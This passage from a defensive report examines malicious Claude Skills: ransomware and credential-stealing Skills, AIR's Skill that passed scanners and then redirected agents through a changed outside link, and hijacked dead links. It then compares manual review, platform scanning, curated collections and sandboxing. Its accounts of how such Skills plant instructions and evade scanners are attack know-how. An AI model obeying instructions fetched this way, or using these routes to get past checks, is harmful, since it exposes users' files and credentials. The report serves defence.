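| Clones that Zenity found | Yes | Yes, attackers changed the Skill | Credential theft |
| TrojanPony | Yes | Partly: the trojan was in the folder but fetched its stealer later | Credential theft |

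Attackers have therefore used each part of Cherny's method except the ransomware. Liu and colleagues list "ransomware delivery" among real-world incidents, but their source is Cato's test. Pogorelec's article on malicious OpenClaw Skills also mentions ransomware, but only in connection with VMware servers. Koi's audit, Snyk's audit and the accounts of TrojanPony don't describe any Skill that encrypted files for ransom.

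One likely reason for the absence of ransomware is that Skills are better suited to stealing credentials. A developer's computer often holds tokens that give access to company systems and code repositories. A thief can use these quietly, whereas victims notice ransomware at once. But attackers would face little technical difficulty in installing ransomware, which they could do through remote control of a computer or with a loader, a program that brings in other malware. ThreatDown has found attackers distributing a loader called GachiLoader as a Skill.

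It is much less clear how many people these Skills have harmed. Koi, Snyk, and Liu and colleagues counted Skills, and AIR counted repositories. Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users* gives nearly 7,000 downloads for one ClawHub uploader, but that figure also doesn't show how many people ran the malware. Snyk writes that it does "not assume every malicious skill results in successful compromise".

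Most of these numbers also come from companies that sell protection against malicious Skills. Koi, Snyk and Zenity each promoted a Skill-checking tool alongside their findings, which gives them a reason to headline the most alarming figure. But the marketplaces removed all the Skills that Liu and colleagues reported, which is some independent evidence that the threat is real.

The TrojanPony case includes stronger evidence of a victim. The 20 hijacked repositories belonged to a real developer, and the attacker got into them with a stolen access token. ThreatRoundup's account does not establish whether the developer lost that token through a malicious Skill.

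## Who should check third-party Skills, and how well the checks work

Anthropic told Cherny that users were responsible for checking Skills. Alternatively, a platform can scan Skills, an organisation can allow only those in an approved collection, or the computer can limit what any Skill can do. Cherny's altered GIF Creator is a useful test of all four approaches because its one harmful part is known.

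### Reading the Skill before installing it

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* has the most detailed guidance on reading Skills. It tells administrators to vet every Skill before deployment, including those that colleagues wrote. It tells reviewers to read every file, search for network calls, check that web addresses lead where they should, and run the scripts in a sandbox to see whether they match the Skill's description. It also tells them to look for instructions to hide actions from the user and for passwords left in the files.

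Anthropic also says that authors should not review their own Skills. It advises organisations to pin each Skill to an exact version, so that an update cannot replace it unnoticed, and to give every update a full security review. They should also record a checksum (a short code that changes if the files change) of the reviewed files and check that it still matches when they deploy the Skill.

Some of these steps would have worked much better than others on Cherny's Skill.

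| Step | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Read every file | The added function, which looked like routine tidying after saving an image |
| Search for network calls | That the function contacts an outside address |
| Check where web addresses lead | An address that the reviewer would have to account for |
| Run the scripts in a sandbox | A normal GIF, plus encrypted files if the ransomware was at the address that day and the sandbox allowed the download |
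| Look for instructions that mislead Claude | Probably nothing, since Cherny describes changing only the code |
| Pin the version and compare checksums | Nothing, if the organisation had reviewed the altered copy in the first place |

Searching for network calls is the most useful step here, because it would have found the download however routine the function looked. Anthropic rates network access as a high concern. It rates bundled scripts the same way, but the original GIF Creator would get that rating too.

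The sandbox test is limited because a reviewer sees only what the outside address supplies on the day of the test. Pinning and checksums protect against a different attack, in which someone changes a Skill's files after people have approved it, as happened with the clones that Zenity found. With Cherny's Skill, the payload at the outside address could change while the files still matched their checksum.

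Following the checklist requires someone who can judge whether each network call is legitimate and has time to repeat the work for every update. Few users can do this, but Anthropic gives similar advice in *Use skills in Claude*, a help page that also covers the free plan.

Even someone who reads a Skill carefully may later run a version they haven't read. When a colleague changes a Skill they have shared through claude.ai, everyone they shared it with automatically gets the new version the next time they use it. Employers can't easily check the Skills either, because administrators can see the names of the Skills that employees upload but not the files.

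### Scanning by the platform or marketplace

Anthropic launched Skill scanning in beta for Enterprise customers on 6 August 2026. The entry in its *Release notes* does not mention Cato's test.

Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains how it works. A scan starts when someone uploads or edits a third-party Skill or a plugin, which is a package that can contain Skills. Claude examines the contents in an isolated environment, usually for a minute or two, and returns one of three results:

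- **Pass:** the Skill installs normally, with no message.
- **Warn:** Claude could not fully verify the Skill. People can still use it after acknowledging a caution banner.
- **Fail:** Claude found malicious content, and the Skill is blocked. The person who uploaded it cannot override this unless they are an owner or have permission to manage the organisation's library.

Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

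Scanning has the advantage of needing no expertise from the user and running again after every edit. One sign it looks for is hidden code execution, which fairly describes Cherny's added function, so it might well have blocked her Skill. But nobody appears to have published a test of this, and the help page gives no detection rate. A "warn" result also leaves the decision to the user, which is not very reassuring given how few of Anthropic's own testers stopped a plainly dangerous command.

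Anthropic excludes several kinds of Skill:

- Skills that were in the organisation before it turned scanning on
- Skills that developers upload through the API
- Skills that users create with Claude
- Skills that arrive through a connected MCP server, a program that links Claude to outside tools and data

The scanner is also unavailable to any organisation that manages its own encryption keys, has Anthropic retain none of its data, or uses Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. This excludes some of the customers with the strictest data requirements.

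#### Skills copied into a Claude Code folder

Scanning does not appear to cover Skills copied directly into a Claude Code folder. Anthropic says Claude Code loads Skills from a folder in the user's home directory and another inside each project. Copying files into either folder doesn't upload them to Anthropic, so it wouldn't start a scan. Anthropic doesn't list this case among the exclusions, but its description of what triggers a scan doesn't include it.

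This is a large gap, because Claude Code is where a malicious Skill can do the most damage. Even if the scanner had existed at the time, it would not have examined Cherny's altered Skill if she installed it by copying the folder. A developer can also acquire a Skill without meaning to, since a project's Skills come with the rest of its files.

Skills that a user has enabled on claude.ai also load in Claude Code when the user signs in with the same account. Some Skills in Claude Code will therefore have been scanned, such as those an Enterprise employee uploaded to claude.ai first.

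#### Smaller customers

Customers on Anthropic's Team plan don't get scanning. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) objects that Anthropic sells the Team plan to groups of 2 to 150 people, while Enterprise has a minimum of 20 seats. A company with ten employees would have to pay for 20 seats to get the scanner. It is also less likely than a larger one to employ anyone who can work through the checklist.

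The default settings strengthen the complaint. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, Team organisations normally start with publishing set to "Open". Any employee can then add a Skill to the company library, and colleagues can install it without a review. On Enterprise, "Open" is usually the default only if scanning is on. Otherwise, an owner has to approve each Skill.

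Anthropic reviews plugins that developers submit to its public directory, so Novaknown slightly overstates its case when it writes that Anthropic checks add-ons only for Enterprise customers. The release notes don't describe what the review involves, and it doesn't protect an employee on a Team plan who uploads a Skill from somewhere else.

#### The comparison with VS Code

Novaknown contrasts Anthropic with Microsoft, which runs a marketplace of extensions for its code editor, VS Code. Extensions carry a similar risk to Skills because they can do whatever VS Code can, including changing files, using the network and starting other programs.

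Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* describes several protections without tying any to a paid plan. Microsoft scans every new extension and update with several antivirus engines and does not publish it until the scan is clear. It also runs extensions in a sandbox to observe their behaviour. It signs each extension, and VS Code checks the signature during installation to confirm the source and that nobody has altered the package. If Microsoft later confirms an extension is malicious, it removes it from the marketplace and VS Code uninstalls it from users' computers.

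According to Novaknown, Claude's add-ons aren't signed. Signing would have helped with Cherny's copy, because changing one function would have invalidated Anthropic's signature on the original. But a signature doesn't show that software is safe. Microsoft signs everything in its marketplace, including any malicious extension that gets past its checks.

Microsoft also has an easier job because it runs the marketplace, whereas Skills circulate as ordinary folders on GitHub and elsewhere. Anthropic cannot scan all of those folders, but it writes the software that loads them, so it could in principle have Claude Code scan each folder the first time it appears.

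Microsoft (2025) described periodically rescanning the whole marketplace and having security engineers review the packages that its systems flag. It also asks users to report suspicious extensions because, it says, "We can't rely on automatic detections alone."

#### What a scan of files cannot cover

Scanners examine the files in a Skill's folder at the time of the scan. Material that a Skill fetches from an outside address can change later without any change to the folder, and this won't trigger a scanner that runs only on uploads and edits. If the scanner followed the link during the scan, it would see only the version available then. At most, it can warn that the Skill depends on outside material, which is also true of many legitimate Skills.

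AIR's June 2026 test exploited this, and its Skill passed every scanner AIR tried. The instructions AIR later put behind the Skill's outside link only sent AIR the user's email address. One scanner's verdict, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), is still online. It rated the Skill safe in April and described the link as part of a standard setup procedure.

The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figure of 26,000 agents comes from AIR alone. The marketplace listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), offers some outside support because it shows about 27,500 installs, but an install doesn't prove that an agent went on to read the changed page.

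Outside links can also become dangerous without the Skill's author intending it. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR later found 925 live Skills that relied on dead links. According to Sequoia, AIR registered the addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia has invested in AIR, so the number of agents deserves some caution, but the weakness is plausible because web addresses often lapse.

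Scanners can also miss malicious content in a Skill's folder. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that malicious Skills it had written passed the public scanners it tested. It did not test Anthropic's scanner.

### Allowing only an approved collection

Trail of Bits concludes that organisations should choose a set of Skills for their employees, rather than leave the decision to a scanner. It also recommends pinning the versions and controlling who can add or update the Skills. It advises against using public Skill marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. Trail of Bits publishes its own curated collection of Skills as open source.

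With a collection of reviewed Skills, one competent review can serve a whole company. "Trusted" also becomes much easier to define, because employees only need to check whether a Skill is in the collection, not who wrote it or whether someone has altered it.

Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans provide most of what this requires. An owner can turn off user-created Skills on claude.ai, which limits employees to Anthropic's built-in Skills and those the organisation has supplied. The owner can also require a review of every submission. The reviewer sees every file and, for an update, what has changed. Everyone else stays on the approved version until the reviewer accepts the new one. This prevents an approval from carrying over to files that nobody has approved, which is the problem Li and colleagues identified.

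Anthropic shows reviewers a "Possible duplicate" tag when a submission resembles a Skill their organisation already has. If the real GIF Creator was in the library, Cherny's altered copy could have triggered the tag and given the reviewer a reason to compare the two.

But an organisation has to choose these settings. Users can create and upload Skills by default, and Enterprise organisations with scanning on normally publish any Skill that passes, without human review. Yet Anthropic says in its enterprise guide that scanning does not replace the review checklist. Owners can also publish their own Skills without review, although Anthropic advises that authors should not review their own Skills.

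Claude Code needs separate controls. An employer can deploy managed settings to every developer's machine, and developers generally cannot override them. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, these settings can limit which plugin marketplaces a developer may add. That limit alone would not stop a developer from copying a Skill into a folder by hand. A stricter policy also restricts some of the Skills that Claude Code loads from folders.

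The main weakness of an approved collection is that somebody still has to review its contents. Trail of Bits can do that for its own collection, but a small company may have nobody who can. Slow reviews also give employees a reason to work around them. People who use Claude on their own have no organisation to choose Skills for them, so in practice they can only use someone else's collection and trust its curator.

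### Limiting what any Skill can do

The sandbox or virtual machine that Cherny recommends limits the damage even if a malicious Skill goes undetected. The other three options all require a person or a scanner to recognise that the Skill is malicious.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes Claude Code's own sandbox. By default, commands inside it can change files only in the current working folder and its subfolders. They can connect only to approved internet domains, and trying to reach a new one triggers a prompt. The operating system applies these limits to every program a command starts, so unlike Claude Code's ordinary prompts, they would cover Cherny's download.

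With the sandbox on, the download in Cato's test should have either failed or triggered a prompt naming an unfamiliar domain. An employer can also block every domain it has not approved, so that the user never has to decide. If the ransomware had arrived anyway, it could have encrypted the working folder but not the user's other documents. That would still be a serious loss if the folder held the user's main project and there was no backup elsewhere.

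The file limit gives less protection against the password stealers that attackers have actually spread. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer by default, so a stealer could still find many stored credentials. The network limit stops it from sending them out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* stresses that a sandbox needs both limits to be effective.

The sandbox also has some practical weaknesses:

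- Users have to turn it on.
- Anthropic lists support for macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows, but describes support for Windows itself as planned. Cherny's test probably ran on Windows.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside. That brings back the approval prompt, although administrators can turn this option off.

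Running all of Claude Code in a virtual machine is stricter than using the built-in sandbox, which covers only the commands Claude runs and the programs they start. But Anthropic warns that data the agent can read can still leak from any isolated environment with network access.

How much isolation inconveniences the user depends on the Skill. A GIF maker needs one folder and probably no network access, so tight limits would hardly affect its user. A Skill that collects sales figures from several online services and files a report on a shared drive needs network access, credentials and permission to write to the drive. A malicious Skill could abuse any permission the user grants. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for stolen data.

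These permissions also apply to Claude Code's commands in general, not to individual Skills. If a user loosens the sandbox restrictions for the sales Skill, the GIF maker gets the same access when it runs under those settings. A user who wanted different limits for each would have to keep them in separate projects or virtual machines, and most people won't go to that trouble for a GIF maker.

Cherny also advises logging file changes, new processes and outbound connections. Logs would help an organisation discover what an approved Skill had done, and an early alert about stolen passwords could give people time to change them. Monitoring is less useful against ransomware, which has to be stopped before it finishes encrypting files.

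Cato sells network security, so it has a commercial interest in this part of the advice. The advice on isolation is less open to that objection. Anthropic also recommends isolation and has released its sandbox software as open source, so people can isolate Skills without buying anything from Cato.
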